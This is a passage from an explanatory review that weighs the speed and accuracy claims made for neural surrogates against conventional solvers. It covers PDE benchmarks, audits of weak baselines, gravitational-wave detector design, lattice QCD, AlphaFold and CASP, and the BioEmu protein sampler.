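A finer grid made the network slower but no more accurate. Its error with 1,000 training solutions stayed between 0.58 and 0.78 percent on all four grids, because the amount of training data, not the grid, limited it. The solver could match that error on a grid of 64 × 64 or 128 × 128, so the solve time to beat stayed at 9 to 24 milliseconds. From the coarsest grid to the finest, the network processed 64 times as many points, its query time rose fourteenfold, and its training time rose from about four minutes to about three and a half hours. With 500 or fewer training solutions on the finest grid, one query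 took longer than a solve with the same error, so no number of queries could make up for the training time.

The choice of baseline accounts for nearly all of this. If Huang and colleagues had timed the solver on the same 512 × 512 grid as the network, where it takes 437 milliseconds, the break-even count would be around 30,000 by their figures, about the same as on the coarsest grid. That comparison would have given the network credit for detail it did not get right.

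The study covers one equation in two dimensions, and a solver that takes milliseconds is hard to beat. The solver ran on a single core and the network on a graphics processor, which favoured the network. However, the group did not tune the network, which would have lowered its error. Each tuning trial adds a full training run, so twenty trials on the smallest grid would raise the break-even count from 31,000 to about 600,000.

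Huang and colleagues also reran a published network designed to learn how heat spreads from a point. The conventional solve for one of its test cases had only 47 unknowns and took 4.35 milliseconds. Training the network took 6.9 hours, as long as 5.7 million of those solves. Based on the network's own calculation time alone, it would take 16 million queries to make up for the training time. With input preparation included, each query took 28 milliseconds, longer than the conventional solve, so the network would never save time. Small problems like this are convenient for testing because their training data take little computation to generate, but a surrogate is least useful for them for the same reason.

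Some conventional methods also do work in advance. A reduced-basis method solves some cases in full and combines them to build later solutions. On the Darcy problem, Huang and colleagues found that it would need 125 to 335 building blocks to match the network, rather than the 30 assumed in the usual estimate, and that it could speed up each query by at most a factor of about 20. They think learned models have an advantage on problems like this one, with sharp jumps between materials. Where the cases differ smoothly in a few quantities, they consider a reduced basis the strongest competitor.

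### How often the baseline is weak

McGreivy and Hakim checked how often published comparisons were fair. They searched for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve an equation from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with that of a conventional method. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed to beat the conventional method.

They judged each of the 76 papers by two rules. The first is to compare at equal accuracy or equal running time. Any solver runs faster on a coarser grid, possibly by orders of magnitude, so a paper that times a less accurate network against the precise solver that generated its data is partly measuring the difference in precision. The second rule is to use an efficient method for the equation, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than a good one. When they were unsure about a baseline, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt.

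Of the 76 papers, 60 (79 percent) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful, and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to claim smaller speedups.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. The table shows six of the ten. Advection is the drift of a pattern at a fixed speed, Burgers' equation is a simplified model of a fluid, and Poisson's equation gives, among other things, the pressure in a flow. DeepONet is another network that learns a family of solutions.

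| Learned method | Equation | Published result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 2D fluid flow | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | 1D advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | 1D Burgers | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Flow solver with learned parts | 2D fluid flow | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
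| Learned grid formulas | 1D Burgers | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |
| Network-based solver | 2D Poisson | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In nine of the ten cases, the stronger solver was at least 100 times as fast as the one in the paper. In seven, it beat the learned method.

The Fourier neural operator was still faster, but by a much smaller margin. The stronger solver describes the flow inside each cell with a curve instead of a single value, so a 7 × 7 grid was enough to match the network's accuracy. The solver ran on a laptop processor and the network on a graphics processor. If the same speed ratio held for the inverse problem described above, a conventional solve would take about 0.035 seconds, and the network would need about 1.4 million queries to save the 12 hours spent preparing it, compared with 20,000 by the published timings. The 1.4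 million figure is an upper estimate, since a faster solver would also have shortened the data generation.

The audit also looked for reporting bias, the tendency for good results to be published more often than bad ones. In a sample of 232 abstracts from the field that mentioned results, 220 gave only positive ones, 12 gave both kinds, and none gave only negative ones. Stronger evidence comes from physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly, usually one case at a time, and are generally much slower than conventional solvers at ordinary simulation. McGreivy and Hakim collected 60 papers that used them on fluid equations. All 60 groups had run a conventional solver to check their accuracy, so they must have known roughly how the times compared. Seven of the 60 papers reported the time comparison, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed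 to beat a conventional solver, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of bias, not proof. They say something else could explain the pattern, though they don't know what. Their audit leaves out weather models, Darcy flow, solid mechanics and problems that work backwards from data, so its 79 percent figure may not apply to those areas.

McGreivy and Hakim also emailed the researchers behind every paper they had judged. They received fifteen replies, covering 23 papers. In seven, the researchers agreed and suggested improvements, in two they added information, and in six they disagreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of their verdicts and one of their ten repeat tests as a result. Meanwhile, the developers of the flow solver with learned parts had run their own test against a stronger conventional method, and the conventional method beat a similar learned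 solver.

Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers*. They fitted a conventional grid scheme, in which only the equation's coefficients were learned, to the same data used to train a Fourier neural operator and two other networks. The scheme's errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than the networks' errors. The scheme had an advantage because the equations it could represent included the true ones, and the networks were given no such information. But anyone who knows the general form of an equation has the same advantage. Chatain and colleagues did not calculate a break-even count.

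*Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) compares 16 learned models with ordinary simulations on deliberately coarse grids. After 80 steps, the best learned model had an error score of 0.316, compared with 0.010 for a simulation on a 64 × 64 grid. Each step starts from the last prediction, so small errors build up. The gap would be smaller for a single step.

The choice of test problems also affects which method looks best, so results from a single benchmark set can mislead. Huang and colleagues compared the Fourier neural operator with U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on three published sets of benchmarks. The Fourier neural operator outperformed U-Net on all 11 tasks in one set, 43 percent in another and 20 percent in the third.

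### Designing gravitational-wave detectors

Surrogates do much better when a single project needs billions of queries. A gravitational-wave detector sends laser light between mirrors several kilometres apart to sense tiny stretches of space. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for new arrangements of mirrors and lasers. The standard simulator, Finesse, runs on ordinary processors and calculates how good a design is, but not which changes would improve it.

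An optimizer can find that direction by changing one setting at a time and rerunning the simulation after each change. For the largest design in the study, with 169 settings, one improvement step takes 170 simulations of about 1.2 seconds each, or more than three minutes. A neural network provides the direction for all the settings in a single backward calculation. One graphics processor could move 20,000 designs one step in under 0.3 seconds.

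The group simulated a million random designs and trained a network on them. They then used the network to improve 200,000 designs over 16,384 steps each and kept a million snapshots from those steps. They simulated the snapshots with Finesse, added them to the training data and trained the network again, for five rounds in all. Including test data, this took 6.6 million Finesse runs. The network evaluated about 16 billion designs, or about 2,500 per Finesse run, which is far above the minimum that the formula sets.

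The timings include data generation and checking on ordinary processors, and training and design on graphics processors. Sensitivity here is the smallest relative stretch of space a detector can pick up, so lower is better. The table shows the time needed to reach a sensitivity of 10⁻²⁰.

| Settings in the design | Simulator alone | With the surrogate, everything counted | End-to-end speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
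| 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 1.3 |
| 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | 3.3 |
| 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | 9.5 |

The surrogate method's advantage grows with the size of the design because the optimizer's computing time per step rises with every added setting, while the network's hardly does. On the largest design, the simulator alone reached a sensitivity of 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ in five days. The surrogate method reached 7.9 × 10⁻²⁴, about 200 times better, in a little over 26 hours. On the smallest design, the simulator's best detector after five days was nearly five times as sensitive as the surrogate's, though the surrogate method had stopped after nine hours.

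These are ratios of waiting time, and the two methods did not use equal hardware. Both had 256 processor cores, but the surrogate method also had up to 11 graphics processors. The baseline may also fall short of McGreivy and Hakim's second rule, because the group did not test a version of the simulator that ran on graphics processors and computed its own gradients, which would be much harder to beat. The designs are still exercises. The group used only a few kinds of component and fixed layouts, and says it would need more kinds of component and more layouts to match the best detectors.

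The Finesse simulator checks the designs that the network proposes, so researchers don't have to trust the network's final answer. A wrong prediction wastes a simulator run, but the result becomes training data.

### Correcting the surrogate in lattice QCD

Physicists who calculate the properties of protons and neutrons have a stricter requirement. Their results should follow only from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the force that binds quarks together, so they can't accept an unknown error from a network. In lattice QCD, they put the theory on a grid of points in space and time, generate many random configurations of the field, and average the quantity they want over them.

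Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for lattice QCD*, describe a way to use a surrogate without that error. Call the exact quantity O, which is slow to compute, and the surrogate's version Õ. With angle brackets for averages,

⟨O⟩ = ⟨Õ⟩ − ⟨Õ − O⟩

The researchers compute the first average with the fast surrogate on all their configurations. The second average is the surrogate's bias, which they estimate by computing both versions on fewer configurations. Subtracting this estimate removes any bias, provided the network did not train on the configurations used for the correction.

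The time saved depends on how closely the surrogate follows the exact quantity from one configuration to the next. If the surrogate takes negligible time, the speedup is Var(O)/Var(O − Õ), where O is the exact quantity, Õ is the surrogate's estimate, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. When the surrogate's errors have a tenth of the variance of the exact quantity, the slow calculation needs about a tenth as many configurations. A poor surrogate saves less time, but the answer is still right.

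Kanwar and colleagues report that researchers have used the method in full-scale calculations only a few times, typically saving about 20 percent of the computing, a speedup of 1.25. They consider this too little to justify the extra human work. Other papers report speedups in the thousands. The speedup here is smaller partly because guaranteeing the result requires running the slow calculation often enough to measure the bias precisely.

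Learned models may have more potential for generating the configurations. The conventional method makes each configuration by changing the previous one. As the grid gets finer, successive configurations become more alike, and the computation needed to get an independent one rises steeply. A learned sampler can draw new configurations directly, and a correction step then restores the exact probabilities. Training takes a lot of computation at the start, but each sample should take less afterwards, so this method has a break-even count too. Kanwar and colleagues show the break-even only as a sketch, without a measured number. As of late 2025, none of these learned methods was the default in large calculations.

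### When the data cost nothing

The formula counts all of the surrogate's training data, which is too strict in some cases. If the data already exist, the γ·N_tr term disappears and the break-even count is τ/(1 − 1/S). This made little difference in the Darcy study, where data generation took 3 percent of the upfront compute. For learned force fields, data generation usually takes most of it. If its data already existed, the magnesium model described earlier would break even almost at once.

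Even a group that generates its own DFT training data can recover the computing time quickly. An MD simulation queries the model at every step, so with femtosecond steps it makes 8,230 queries, the number of training calculations in the magnesium project, in about 8 picoseconds of simulated time. For a system similar in size to the training examples, one run of that length would save about as much computing time as the training data took.

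A chemist who trains a model on OMol25 doesn't have to generate the data, and one who downloads a finished model doesn't have to train it either. Meta still had to run the DFT calculations, so whether the dataset was worth making depends on the total number of queries everyone makes to models trained on it. That total is hard to measure, but it could easily be large enough to justify the calculations.

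Training data can also take less compute to generate than the solves the network replaces. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) studies networks that become more accurate than the solver that generated their training data. A fair comparison is then with a more precise, slower conventional solve, which makes γ less than 1, and the network can break even after fewer queries than it had training runs.

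Some users also care more about the time per query than the training time. Shateri and colleagues give the example of controlling an engine while it runs. If the solver is too slow to use there, a network that trains overnight and then answers in milliseconds can be useful after a handful of queries.

The formula fits worst when the training data come from experiments, as AlphaFold's mostly did. No conventional solver could have predicted the same structures as accurately with a reasonable amount of computing, so there is no c_cl to put into the formula. The model's usefulness depends instead on how often its predictions are right, which researchers can find out only by comparing them with measurements the model has never seen.

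## Blind tests of protein structure prediction

Structural biologists have tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994, in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Laboratories about to determine a protein's structure give the organisers its amino acid sequence, and research groups have about three weeks to predict the structure. Nobody can train a model on the measured structures because they are not yet public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurement. Assessors may not compete in the categories they judge (CASP, 2026).

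The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The scoring program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids, each represented by one carbon atom, that lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions. It repeats the count for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it, is the average of the four percentages:

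GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 60 percent of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 85 percent within 2, 95 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 85. According to a rough guide in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021), a score of 70 means the overall shape is right, 90 means the atomic details are right too, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

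### The jump in 2020

For years the best scores on the hardest proteins, those with no detectable relative of known structure, stayed around 40. The first version of AlphaFold reached a median of 58.9 on these proteins in 2018. AlphaFold 2, a redesigned version, reached 87 on them in 2020 and 92.4 across all categories.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best of the 146 entries had an error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five of about 100 targets, three of which were parts of larger complexes.

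AlphaFold 2's results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, suspected cheating. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts that the organisers then added a target, a membrane protein from a single-celled organism, on which AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 and the next best groups about 55. The laboratory that supplied the protein had X-ray data but had failed for about a decade to determine the structure from them. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, it solved the structure in half an hour.

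The model was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after its training data ended and that had no close relative in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms.

### How AlphaFold 2 skips the folding path

A protein chain could take an enormous number of shapes. Bouatta and colleagues cite an estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10⁵² years to find the right one by random search. Real chains take milliseconds to seconds because the forces between atoms steer them. An MD simulation follows the chain's motion step by step, while AlphaFold 2 uses evidence from evolution to predict the final shape.

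Programs first search sequence databases for relatives of the protein in other species and line them up position by position. DeepMind built one of these databases from 2.2 billion sequences. A mutation in one amino acid often weakens its contact with a neighbour, and natural selection then favours a change in the neighbour that restores the fit. Positions that tend to change together across many relatives therefore probably touch in the folded protein, even when they are far apart along the chain.

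The network works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions and builds up information about how they sit relative to each other. In each of the network's 48 blocks, the two tables update one another. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network also updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

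A second part of the network turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates each into place. The chain doesn't have to stay connected during these moves, so the pieces can take routes that no real protein could. A short calculation with a classical force field then repairs the bonds, which makes the structure physically plausible but no more accurate.

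The whole network then runs again with its own output as an additional input, for four passes in total. This improves accuracy, although reusing output makes errors build up in many models. The improvement is probably because every pass also receives the original sequences and because the reused outputs were compared with the right answer during training.

Jumper and colleagues extracted the network's predicted structure after each block. For some proteins the right fold appeared within a few blocks, but for ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging pieces through nearly all of them. These series of structures have no time scale and no forces, and their order comes from the network's arithmetic, so they don't show how a protein physically folds, even though they look like films of folding.

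The method depends heavily on the sequences of related proteins. Accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and adding more than about 100 helps little. When DeepMind left out two of its large sequence collections, the average score on the 2020 proteins fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

### Minutes of computing against months

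On one Nvidia V100, a graphics processor from 2017, the network takes about a minute for a protein of 384 amino acids and about two hours for one of 2,500. The database search runs on ordinary processors and adds some time.

The proteins that Anton folded had 80 amino acids or fewer, and each run covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond. The 2019 graphics processor described earlier simulates about 1.2 microseconds a day, so one such run would take it roughly 80 to 800 days. The per-query speedup is therefore between about 100,000 and a million. In practice it would be somewhat lower, because small proteins can be simulated faster than the benchmark used to measure the processor's speed. Most proteins fold too slowly for anyone to simulate, so no speedup can be calculated for them.

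Some users give up part of this speed advantage to try to get better answers. In the 2024 contest, the MassiveFold group supplied about 8,000 AlphaFold predictions for each of many targets, so that other groups could pick the best. At a minute each, 8,000 predictions take about five and a half days on one graphics processor. The extra predictions generally didn't bring the best results closer to experiment, though they helped some weaker groups.

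Training AlphaFold took surprisingly little computing. Each network took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, or about 1,400 core-days. DeepMind trained an initial network and then five final ones, so the total was probably around 8,400 core-days, not counting earlier experiments with the design. If a core does about as much work as a graphics processor, that is the computing time of about ten one-millisecond simulations. By the break-even formula, AlphaFold would have saved as much computing as its training used after about ten proteins.

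### Who paid for the training data

That calculation leaves out the training data, which are the measured structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Jumper and colleagues say that experiments have determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, and that a single structure can take months or years. The RCSB, the archive's American operator, has estimated that a structure costs about $100,000 on average, so determining 200,000 structures again would cost about $20 billion.

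Governments and universities paid for these experiments over about fifty years, for other reasons, so the data cost DeepMind almost nothing. Dividing the experiments' $20 billion cost by the 200 million predictions in AlphaFold's public database gives about $100 per prediction, still a thousandth of the cost of a measured structure.

The range of the structures also mattered. Between 2000 and 2015, the Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme, systematically chose proteins to measure that would cover the possible shapes. The biophysicist Vincenzo Carnevale told Physics Today that by the end the programme was no longer finding anything new. A contest protein in 2020 could therefore be new to every entrant but still be made of familiar parts.

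DeepMind supplemented the measured structures with predicted ones. It used the initial network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept those with high confidence. These made up three-quarters of the examples in the final training and considerably improved accuracy, because they let the network learn from sequences whose structures nobody had determined experimentally.

AlphaFold therefore bypasses simulation. Its training used no MD runs, and a prediction needs none beyond the brief repair of the bonds. It still depends on experiment, because every prediction draws on measured structures and sequenced genomes, but it extends those measurements to many more proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) notes that decades of experiments had covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins,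 and uses AlphaFold to predict structures for nearly all of those proteins.

### The rounds since 2020

Other groups quickly built on AlphaFold 2, whose code DeepMind released. In 2022 they used it to predict how several proteins fit together, and accuracy on such complexes rose sharply. In the 2024 round, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of that round, found almost no further improvement for single proteins. The organisers think most predictions already match the experiments as closely as experimental error allows. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictions got the fold right for every protein assessed.

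The same round showed how much the method depends on related sequences and examples. An antibody and the virus protein it attacks do not evolve together over millions of years, so their sequences hold little evidence of where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30 percent of the complexes, especially those involving antibodies, as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. The most successful group on antibodies combined AlphaFold with docking, an older method that fits two molecules together using approximate physics, but still did poorly on three of eight targets.

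Predictions were worse for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds. Almost all of them were poor unless a related structure was already known, and learned models did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of data. The PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Here too, the best group combined a learned model with a physics-based one.

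AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind RNA, DNA and small molecules such as drugs. The organisers ran it as a control on drug-like molecules, and it beat every entrant. Its median error was just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist would want about that accuracy before choosing which compound to make next, so roughly half of its predictions were accurate enough for that.

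Predictions of how strongly each molecule binds were much less accurate. The best had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.42, which means that about 71 percent of pairs were in the right order, against 50 percent for guessing. The predictions did not improve when the organisers gave the groups the measured structures. Even an accurate structure is evidently not enough to predict the energies that determine binding strength.

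By 2026 AlphaFold 3 had open competitors, and Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that three of them, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, beat it. Tamarind Bio sells access to such models, but it says it doubted the developers' results until its own tests confirmed them. ESMFold2 came with a free atlas of predicted structures that vastly extends the range of known proteins, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026).

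The organisers wrote that the 2024 results suggested a "performance plateau", and they designed the 2026 round around the weak areas. Its results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best structure. The ranking shows that combining models still helps, but we would need scores on comparable targets to tell whether the plateau has ended.

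### What a predicted structure leaves out

AlphaFold outputs one or a few structures, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. It does not give the folding path or any rates. Bouatta and colleagues compare structure prediction to a powerful new experimental technique, and a measured structure also lacks the path and rates.

It also gives no reliable estimate of how much time a protein spends in each of its shapes. The 2024 contest included ten targets with more than one known shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but groups predicted a previously unseen shape accurately in only one case, and the PDB already held distant relatives of that protein in the same shape. In another test, groups predicted the range of positions of a flexible link six amino acids long. They could submit up to 1,000 shapes with the share of time spent in each, but none of the 35 submissions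 came close to matching both kinds of measurement. Learned samplers such as BioEmu are designed to estimate these shares.

The effects of mutations are also hard to predict, because changing one amino acid can destabilize a protein or stop it from working while hardly altering the family of related sequences that AlphaFold relies on. Yuan and colleagues describe a related failure in the 2024 contest. The target was a piece of a viral protein that the laboratory had cut short. In the experiment, the cut end folded back and joined a sheet in the rest of the protein. Most predictions instead showed it as a long helix, the shape that AlphaFold 3 predicts for the uncut protein.

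The predictions also rest on unstated assumptions about a protein's surroundings. DeepMind trained AlphaFold to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, so it can correctly predict a protein's shape around an iron-bearing haem group that is missing from its input. This helps biologists who want the working form but misleads those who want to know what the protein does without the haem.

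### Physics or recall

These failures add to a debate about whether the networks have learned physics or mostly recall examples. If they have learned physics, they should work on proteins and drugs unlike any in the training data, where recall should fail.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold has learned some of the physics of folding. Yuan and colleagues note that it predicts the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins well without related sequences. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) withheld the related sequences and gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures, many of them wrong. The network's confidence ranked the candidates by accuracy better than existing scoring programs did. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that the network had learned something like an energy function, a score that is lowest for the true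 structure. On this view, it uses related sequences only to find where to start its search.

A function that ranks structures well could, however, reflect which arrangements are common in the PDB rather than their energy. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, using proteins that switch between two folds. With an enormous number of attempts, AlphaFold found the second fold for 35 percent of the proteins that were probably in its training data. For proteins outside the training data, the models found it in one case out of seven. A true energy function would also separate high-energy shapes from low-energy ones, but AlphaFold's confidence scores did not.

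The evidence that models recall their training examples is stronger for drugs. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including AlphaFold 3, on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark they built from 2,600 protein–drug and similar complexes published after the models' training data ended. The models did well on complexes that resembled their training examples and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Blind testing alone would have missed this, because an unpublished structure can still closely resemble a published one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues give the same warning about their own 2024 results, since the PDB already held similar complexes for most of the drug targets.

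In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) took a protein that binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, and replaced the amino acids that hold the ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of the attractions that had held the ATP, yet the co-folding models still placed it in the same spot. When the researchers filled the site with bulky amino acids instead, the models still tended to put the ATP there, sometimes on top of other atoms.

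Defenders of the models reasonably reply that the PDB contains almost no examples of molecules failing to bind, so the models learned where a molecule sits if it binds, not whether it binds. They also point out that a protein with a dozen simultaneous changes in its binding site is unlike anything in nature. But a chemist designing a new drug often needs to know whether a molecule will bind, and a model that had learned the forces reasonably well would not put two atoms in the same place.

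Another reply is that recall is often enough in practice, because companies do much of their chemistry on well-studied proteins for which similar complexes are known. All four company data sets in the 2024 contest involved such proteins.

The networks reached a median score of 87 on proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. They can't have done this by looking up whole structures, so they have learned general rules for how pieces of protein pack together. Those rules seem to hold where there are many training examples, as there are for single protein chains but not for drugs, RNA or rare shapes. General-purpose AI systems also depend on existing data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can use sequence and structure databases, and much worse when they can't.

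### Why AlphaFold has few equals

Bouatta and colleagues list three things that protein structure shares with the board game Go, which DeepMind had mastered earlier: a vast number of possibilities, a clear score and a large amount of data. Many scientific problems have the first, but few have the other two. Proteins had some other advantages as well.

Protein structure prediction required nearly the same kind of answer for every protein. Most proteins in the PDB have one main structure, their sequence largely determines it, and laboratories report it in a standard form. Measurements of how strongly a drug binds depend on the method and the conditions, so results from different laboratories are harder to pool. Unlike materials and drug molecules, proteins also have evolutionary relatives, whose billions of sequences formed a second data set that cost little to collect and held clues to the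 structure.

The network's design helped it learn from a data set that is small by the standards of AI. Its developers built in geometric facts, such as the rule about triangles, so it didn't have to learn them from examples. That took people who understood both proteins and neural networks. CASP then gave them a test they couldn't cheat on and decades of earlier results to measure progress against.

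The 2024 results are a rough check on this account because they come from nearly the same networks applied to neighbouring problems. Accuracy dropped where related sequences were uninformative (antibodies), where few structures were known (RNA) and where the archive lacked the quantity being predicted (binding strength, time spent in each shape). The network's design therefore can't fully explain AlphaFold's success. RNA may also be harder for chemical reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

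If data are the main limit, the remedy is more experiments. OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins with drug-like molecules in five years, more than twice as many structures as the PDB gathered in fifty. The developers of OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, are working with drug companies to train on private structures without making them public. For RNA, where each new structure is still expensive, no comparable supply of data is in sight. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that models could train on their own best predictions, as AlphaFold 2 did, but AlphaFold 2 started with many thousands of measured structures.

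## Learned samplers tested against the long simulations they imitate

Learned samplers are meant to estimate, in minutes or hours on one graphics processor, how much time a protein spends in each of its shapes. AlphaFold does not estimate this. Long molecular dynamics (MD) simulations supply much of the samplers' training data and the reference answers for many of their tests.

### Drawing a shape without simulating the path

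A protein in water keeps changing shape. Over a long enough time, at a constant temperature, the share of time it spends in an arrangement x is proportional to

exp(−U(x)/kT)

where U(x) is the energy of the arrangement, including the surrounding water, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Physicists call this the equilibrium or Boltzmann distribution. An MD run samples it by wandering from shape to shape. Each frame closely resembles the previous one, so the run has to cross between shapes many times before the shares settle down.

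BioEmu is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to known structures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new structure, BioEmu starts from pure noise and removes it in 30 to 50 steps. If one shape is nine times as common as another in the training data, BioEmu should produce it nine times as often. Each structure starts from fresh noise, so it doesn't depend on the one before, and BioEmu doesn't have to wander from shape to shape as a simulation does. The review *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025) treats this independence, at a fixed amount of computation per sample, as the defining property of such models.

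BioEmu processes the protein's sequence with the part of AlphaFold 2 that handles related sequences, which has to run only once per protein. It can then draw 10,000 structures in minutes to a few hours. That takes at most 500,000 passes through the network, while 100 microseconds of MD takes 40 billion steps at Anton's step length. BioEmu outputs little more than the protein's backbone, so a separate program has to add the side chains.

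### What an error of 1 kcal/mol means

Developers usually score samplers by free-energy error. The free-energy difference between two shapes, A and B, follows from the shares of time p that the protein spends in them:

ΔG = −kT ln(p_A / p_B)

At room temperature kT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so an error of ε in ΔG multiplies or divides the ratio of the two shares by exp(ε/0.6), which is about 5 for an error of 1 kcal/mol.

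| Free-energy error (kcal/mol) | Factor on the ratio | Estimate for a shape with a true share of 10% | Estimate for a shape with a true share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.7 | 6% to 16% | 38% to 62% |
| 0.74 | 3.5 | 3% to 28% | 22% to 78% |
| 1.00 | 5.4 | 2% to 37% | 16% to 84% |
| 1.63 | 15 | 0.7% to 63% | 6% to 94% |

An error of 1 kcal/mol would not change the conclusion that a protein is mostly folded if its folded state is 4 kcal/mol more stable than its unfolded state. Such a protein is unfolded about 0.1 percent of the time, and the error would still leave the estimate below 1 percent. But for a protein that switches between two nearly equally stable shapes, the same error can reverse which one appears more common.

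### How Microsoft trained BioEmu

*Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes how BioEmu learned from each of its three kinds of data. In the first stage, the researchers processed AlphaFold's predicted structures so that the model learned to connect one sequence with several shapes.

The MD runs in the second stage covered thousands of small and medium-sized proteins. About 46 milliseconds of the simulated time covered 1,100 domains, the common building blocks of proteins. Few of these runs were long enough to reach equilibrium, so where possible the group corrected the shares with measured stabilities or with Markov state models, which estimate long-run behavior by combining many short runs.

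The stability measurements in the third stage covered 502,442 variants of 361 proteins. They don't include structures, so the group needed a new training method. They drew rough samples in eight denoising steps, enough to tell a folded chain from an unfolded one, then compared the folded fraction with the measurement and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Training on experimental data this way can correct some of the errors of the force fields behind the MD data.

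### The comparison with Anton

To test whether a sampler can learn long simulations at all, Lewis and colleagues used the Anton runs of 12 fast-folding proteins described earlier. For each protein, they took a model trained only on AlphaFold's structures, trained it further on the Anton runs of the other 11, and drew 10,000 structures of that protein.

The free-energy error averaged 0.74 kcal/mol, ranging from 0.30 for BBA, a small protein, to 1.63 for the λ-repressor, a protein from a virus that infects bacteria. Before the extra training, the model could produce the folded shape but did poorly on the rest of the distribution. Afterwards it produced folded and unfolded states for all 12 proteins, and many of the half-folded states. Lewis and colleagues note that two classical force fields typically differ from each other by about as much as BioEmu differed from Anton. But the Anton runs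 have force-field errors of their own, which can add to BioEmu's error.

On an Nvidia Titan V graphics processor, generating the 10,000 samples took less than a minute for the smallest protein and about an hour for the λ-repressor. Lewis and colleagues estimate that the Anton runs would have taken from 2,000 to more than 100,000 hours on the same processor. The speedup per query is four to five orders of magnitude.

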